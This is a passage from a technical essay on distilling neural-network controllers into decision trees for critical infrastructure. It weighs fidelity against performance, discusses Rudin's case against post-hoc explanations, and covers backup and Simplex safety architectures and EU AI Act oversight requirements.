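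Such gains don't come from copying the network more closely on the recorded states. Suppose pruning replaces two leaves with one that takes their most common action. Let $l_a$ and $r_a$ be the numbers of recorded states in the left and right leaves where the network chose action $a$. Then

$$\max_a (l_a + r_a) \le \max_a l_a + \max_a r_a$$

Merging two leaves of the tree can lower its agreement with the teacher on the states in those leaves or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, even if the return rises. For example, if the left leaf has 30 idle states and 10 switches, and the right leaf has 5 idle states and 15 switches, the tree matches the teacher on 45 states before the merger and 35 after it.

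Improving return can also widen the gap without removing any leaves. Suppose each of the network's 200 routine switches in leaf A lowers return by one unit. An optimiser that replaced them with *do nothing* would raise return by 200 and lower agreement by two percentage points. This is an improvement if the tree is meant to replace the network, but if it is meant to explain the network, it no longer shows the wasteful switches that the network still makes.

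The trees in the pruning study already performed differently from their teachers before any pruning. The LunarLander tree that outscored its teacher can't have imitated it perfectly, since a tree that always took the network's action would earn the same return on average. The HalfCheetah tree earned little more than half its teacher's reward, so it could improve a lot, but it could run faster either by copying its teacher more closely or by finding a different gait. The team would have to record the tree's agreement with its teacher after each edit to know which had caused any gain.

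Optimising by return also risks deleting branches that are rarely needed. If a branch is needed in one episode out of 100, a test of 50 episodes has about a 60% chance of never needing it, in which case removing the branch would not lower the measured return. A team can protect such branches by adding emergency episodes to the test, or by barring the algorithm from deleting any leaf that handles critical states.

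### Training a tree without a teacher

A tree policy can be trained directly from experience, without a neural network, using an older method called *fitted Q iteration*. This did worse than distillation when Bastani and colleagues compared the two on pole balancing. Fitted Q iteration earned 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 episodes, while VIPER's trees earned the full 200, and VIPER's episode count included those used to train its network.

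Vos and Verwer's directly optimised trees did better than VIPER's, but on small problems. A teacher makes larger problems easier by supplying a target action for each state, so training becomes ordinary classification instead of a long trial-and-error search.

A tree trained without a teacher has nothing to diverge from, but it can't be used to explain a network that someone else is running. It can also have dangerous faults, and its designers can't look for them by examining states where it disagrees with a teacher. A compromise is to distil a tree first and then continue training it in the simulator, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest as a way to improve their rules further.

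## When should the distilled policy replace the network?

A distilled tree should replace its network when it controls the system at least as well, including in emergencies. Every later test, proof and audit of the tree will apply to the policy that is actually running. If the tree loses too much performance, the network has to stay in control, and the team has to keep an explanation of it up to date. A team can also run both and switch to a cautious backup when the tree and network disagree, but a tree that learned from a network tends to share its mistakes, so the two may agree when both are wrong.

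### Why an explanation can't be perfect

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for replacement. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation used alongside a model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, someone who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong can't trust the explanation or the model.

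A distilled policy can copy its network perfectly, but a perfect copy is usually too long for a person to follow. The exact trees that Chang and colleagues produced choose the same action as their networks in every state, yet they are hard to read. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes this as a dilemma, because a completely accurate explanation would be as opaque as the model and a simpler one has to contain some falsehood.

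Rudin's conclusion also concerns the model as a whole. If a verifier proves that a tree and its network agree throughout one leaf, the tree predicts the network's action perfectly there, but the network is still needed elsewhere. The run-time check described earlier catches mismatched actions, but not cases where the tree gives the wrong reasons for a matching action, which Rudin considers a more important problem.

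She objects to leaving a black box in control and attaching an explanation to it, but not to using one during development, for example to find out how much performance is achievable. A teacher network that only helps to train a tree fits that development role.

### How much performance a readable controller loses

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models perform worse on structured data with meaningful features. When she helped predict electrical failures across New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. She also describes a list of three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

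But these models make one prediction at a time, whereas a controller's mistakes affect the states it meets next. Rudin's recommended way of building small models can also neglect emergencies. It minimises

$$\text{share of examples misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training examples. In the earlier recording of 10,000 states, the 20 emergencies make up 0.2%, so the best model under this formula would not include a rule just for them. A team that wants such a rule would have to lower $\lambda$ or give emergencies more weight.

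Whether a readable controller can match its network depends on the task. The grid tree outlasted its network, while the pruned HalfCheetah tree kept little more than half of its network's reward. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested neural control in real buildings in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, comparing it with the hand-written rules that normally run a cooling plant. The networks used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a mixed-use commercial building, even though engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. The comparison didn't include a distilled tree, which might keep most of that saving or very little of it.

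Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require organisations to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. For a neural network that controls cooling, that would mean distilling it into a tree and publishing the cooling system's energy use under the tree's control. Under either proposal, performance would have to include failures in critical states as well as average return.

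### What an imperfect explanation is good for

The other reply is that imperfect explanations still help. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used a black-box system to look for lung lesions. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its prediction. They were also more likely to follow its correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. The paper also cites a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

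Neither result transfers easily to a control room. A radiologist can examine the X-ray and form an independent opinion, but an operator with minutes to stop a cascade of overloads may not have time to form one. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that explanations can't reliably reveal when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

Rudin is more optimistic than her critics that an imperfect explanation can uncover a fault. She describes a network that read X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable", which identified the type of machine, and writes that even an explanation of the network would have exposed this. Her critics accept that such explanations can uncover faults, but the two sides disagree about whether people should rely on them when making decisions.

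*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* compares explanations to scientific models, which leave things out but are still useful if people know where they depart from reality. For a distilled tree, that means telling operators how often the tree matches the network in each class of critical states.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) raises a different objection, that many designs described as inherently interpretable later turned out to give unfaithful explanations. Its example is attention, a component of language models whose weights people had taken as reasons for the output. An ordinary decision tree used as a controller doesn't have this problem, because the tests on its path are the whole computation. But *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation shows what a model relies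 on, not whether the world works that way. Engineers who understand a tree perfectly therefore still need a simulation to find out whether its rule is safe.

### The cost of upkeep

Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling networks every day on all the data collected so far. If operators relied on a distilled tree to explain such a controller, the tree could be out of date by the next morning. Rudin warns that anyone who keeps both a black box and an explanation has two models to troubleshoot. Frequent retraining means repeating that work.

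New operating data arrives too slowly to test a new tree each day. A building that records its state every five minutes produces 288 states a day, most of them routine, while a useful test needs about 300 independent critical states by the earlier calculation. The team would therefore have to keep a permanent set of critical states and run both the new network and the tree on it after each retraining. This takes little computing time, but the set gradually goes out of date as new networks steer the building into different conditions.

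Replacing the tree every day would also confuse its readers, because a small change in the data can alter a tree's first test and rearrange everything below it. It may be better to keep the old tree until it fails the fidelity tests. To check predictions, Luo and colleagues changed one setting, such as the chilled-water temperature, by half a degree and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. A team could apply the same change to the network and the tree after each retraining and see whether they still respond alike.

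Operators also need a rule for when the tree and the network disagree. If the tree is used only to explain the network, a mismatch isn't evidence that the tree's action is better, so operators shouldn't substitute it. They could check the network's action against physical limits if time allows, and record the state for the next round of distillation.

A tree that replaces the network avoids this routine, but it keeps any errors it copied from the teacher and may handle unusual states less well. It also stays the same while the plant changes. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated them, and that chillers lost efficiency over months until someone cleaned them. Suppose a tree starts a second chiller when the water is above 45 °F. If the sensor drifts until it reads one degree too high, the chiller starts when the water is actually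 above 44 °F. An engineer can find that threshold in the tree and correct it, which nobody could do in a network. But the cooling networks had learned to compensate for some sensor error.

Any substantial change to a replacement requires new closed-loop tests, which are slow without a good simulator. Each of the building trials took three months, alternating daily between the networks and the old rules so that both ran in similar weather. An easier first step is the "shadow mode" that *LC-Opt* plans for data centres, in which a new controller receives live sensor readings and the system logs its decisions without acting on them, then compares them with the current controller's. This would show where a tree's decisions differ from its network's on real data, but not what happens in the states that the tree's own mistakes would create.

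### Running both policies with a backup

A team can also run both policies, using the network's action when the two agree and a conservative backup controller when they don't. The table below uses invented numbers to show what would happen in 10,000 critical states, where a dangerous action always leads to failure.

| Network's action | Tree's action | States | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The same | 9,000 | Network acts |
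| Safe | Different but safe | 700 | False alarm |
| Safe | Dangerous | 200 | False alarm |
| Dangerous | Safe | 30 | Caught |
| Dangerous | Different and dangerous | 10 | Caught |
| Dangerous | The same | 60 | Missed |

On its own, the network fails 100 times. With the backup, the 60 shared mistakes still cause failures, and the backup takes over in the 940 states where the policies differ. If the backup fails in a share $p$ of those states, the total is $60 + 940p$, which is below 100 only if $p$ is less than about 4.3%, the network's own failure rate in those states (40 out of 940). Using the backup therefore reduces failures only if it does better than the network in the states that set off the alarm.

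In a power grid, this rules out doing nothing as the backup, because the network kept the grid running far longer. The grid tree also disagreed with its network in more than a fifth of stressed test states, so the backup would control the grid for much of the time it was under stress. Dmitruka and Freivalds do recommend falling back to conservative operation, but they propose it for grid states unlike the training data. They also want hard limits on permitted actions and regard the tree as a candidate controller, not a safety-certified one.

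A looser alarm would go off only if the tree's action were not among the network's top three, which would happen in about one in 1,000 of the same test states. But it would not go off if the network ranked a dangerous switch first and the tree's action, which was safe, second.

Greater fidelity makes the tree a worse monitor of the network. A perfect copy would never disagree with the network and so would never raise an alarm, and a close copy mostly repeats the network's errors. A monitor built separately, from different data or from physical rules, has a better chance of catching those errors.

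Robotics experiments give further reasons for caution. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) found that two branches of one robot policy could disagree widely without either being wrong, because a task often has several good solutions. A low disagreement rate wasn't reassuring either, since it could come from chance or from both branches always choosing the same option. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a safeguard triggered by disagreement changed a robot's success rate by 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +1.4). Once episode length was controlled for, disagreement predicted failure only from about the robot's eighth replan onward.

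### Backups triggered by physical danger

A backup can instead take over when the network's action would bring the system too close to a physical limit. This can catch a mistake that both policies share. Engineers call this design a Simplex architecture. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a simulated local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A network had to keep the solar panels' voltage within 3% of its target, with a classical controller as the backup.

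The researchers first derived a *barrier certificate* for the backup. This is a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state and can't fall below zero from a positive value while the backup is in control. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the system predicts the value of $h$ one step ahead if the network's action $u$ goes through. It switches to the backup if

$$\hat h(x,u) - \lambda(u) \le 0$$

where $\hat h$ is the prediction and $\lambda(u)$ is the largest error it could contain. It also switches if the state is so near its operating limits that this error bound might not hold.

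The backup never took over in 100 ordinary runs on each of three grid layouts. When the researchers substituted a controller that kept raising the voltage, the backup took over about three steps before the voltage would have left the safe range. A search of 100,000 starting states also found between five and eight inputs per layout that fooled the network. All of them caused violations when the network ran alone, but none did with the backup in place.

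An unnecessary switch would have slowed voltage control somewhat, since on one layout the backup took 102 milliseconds to settle the voltage and the network took 67. The system limits this slowdown by returning control to the network once the danger has passed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the backup stays in control permanently.

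The guarantee depends on an accurate mathematical model of the grid, and Damare and colleagues leave the handling of noise in that model to future work. A distilled tree could serve as the backup if someone proved it safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof. Still, a tree copied from the network may fail in the same emergency as the network, and a separately designed classical controller is less likely to.

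Engineers can also find the disagreements in advance, as in aircraft collision avoidance. The original policy there is an enormous table of advisories, and the student is a network that compresses it to fit the aircraft's computer. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that such networks match the table in only about 57% to 70% of the states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) therefore check every entry in simplified versions of the table and store the ones that the network gets wrong. The networks in their best designs reproduce at least 97% of the entries, and the stored exceptions correct the rest.

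This works because the table is the specification and has a finite number of entries. The guarantee covers only those entries, not the states between them. A team that replaced a network with a tree could also store exceptions, but it might be preserving the network's mistakes. A list of exceptions would suit a tree meant to explain the network, because it would show exactly which of the checked states the tree and the network disagree on.

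The cooling trials by Luo and colleagues used disagreement in real buildings, but between several networks rather than between a network and a tree. For each possible action, the networks predicted whether the plant would stay within its limits. The controller added a margin to the average prediction, and the margin grew with the spread between the predictions. Suppose the water must stay below 45 °F, the average prediction is 44, and the margin equals the standard deviation. The action is allowed if the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees and ruled out if it is 2. Disagreement therefore restricts the controller's choices without shutting it off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the old rules take over if no safe action remains, and that the evidence consists of two field trials, not a broad rollout.

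### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply or road traffic. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The system's instructions must also cover, where applicable, its ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output" (Springlex, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*).

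The European Commission's *Article 14* page, on human oversight, lists what the people in charge must be able to do. They must understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly with the tools available, and stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to override it or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Neither article mentions the fidelity of explanations. A regulator could argue that operators can't interpret a network's output correctly if the tree they consult is often wrong, but the articles set no limit on how often it can be wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight remains difficult to define and to test for. Rudin found a similar gap in the EU's data-protection law, which didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be faithful to the model.

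These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The part of the Act that contains both articles now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The Commission's updated text shows no change to Article 14.

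Replacing the network with a decision tree makes the controller's output easier to interpret, but doesn't make the system easier to stop safely. Switching off a grid controller during an overload leaves the grid under the do-nothing policy unless a person or a backup takes over, so the provider has to plan for that whether the tree or the network is in control.
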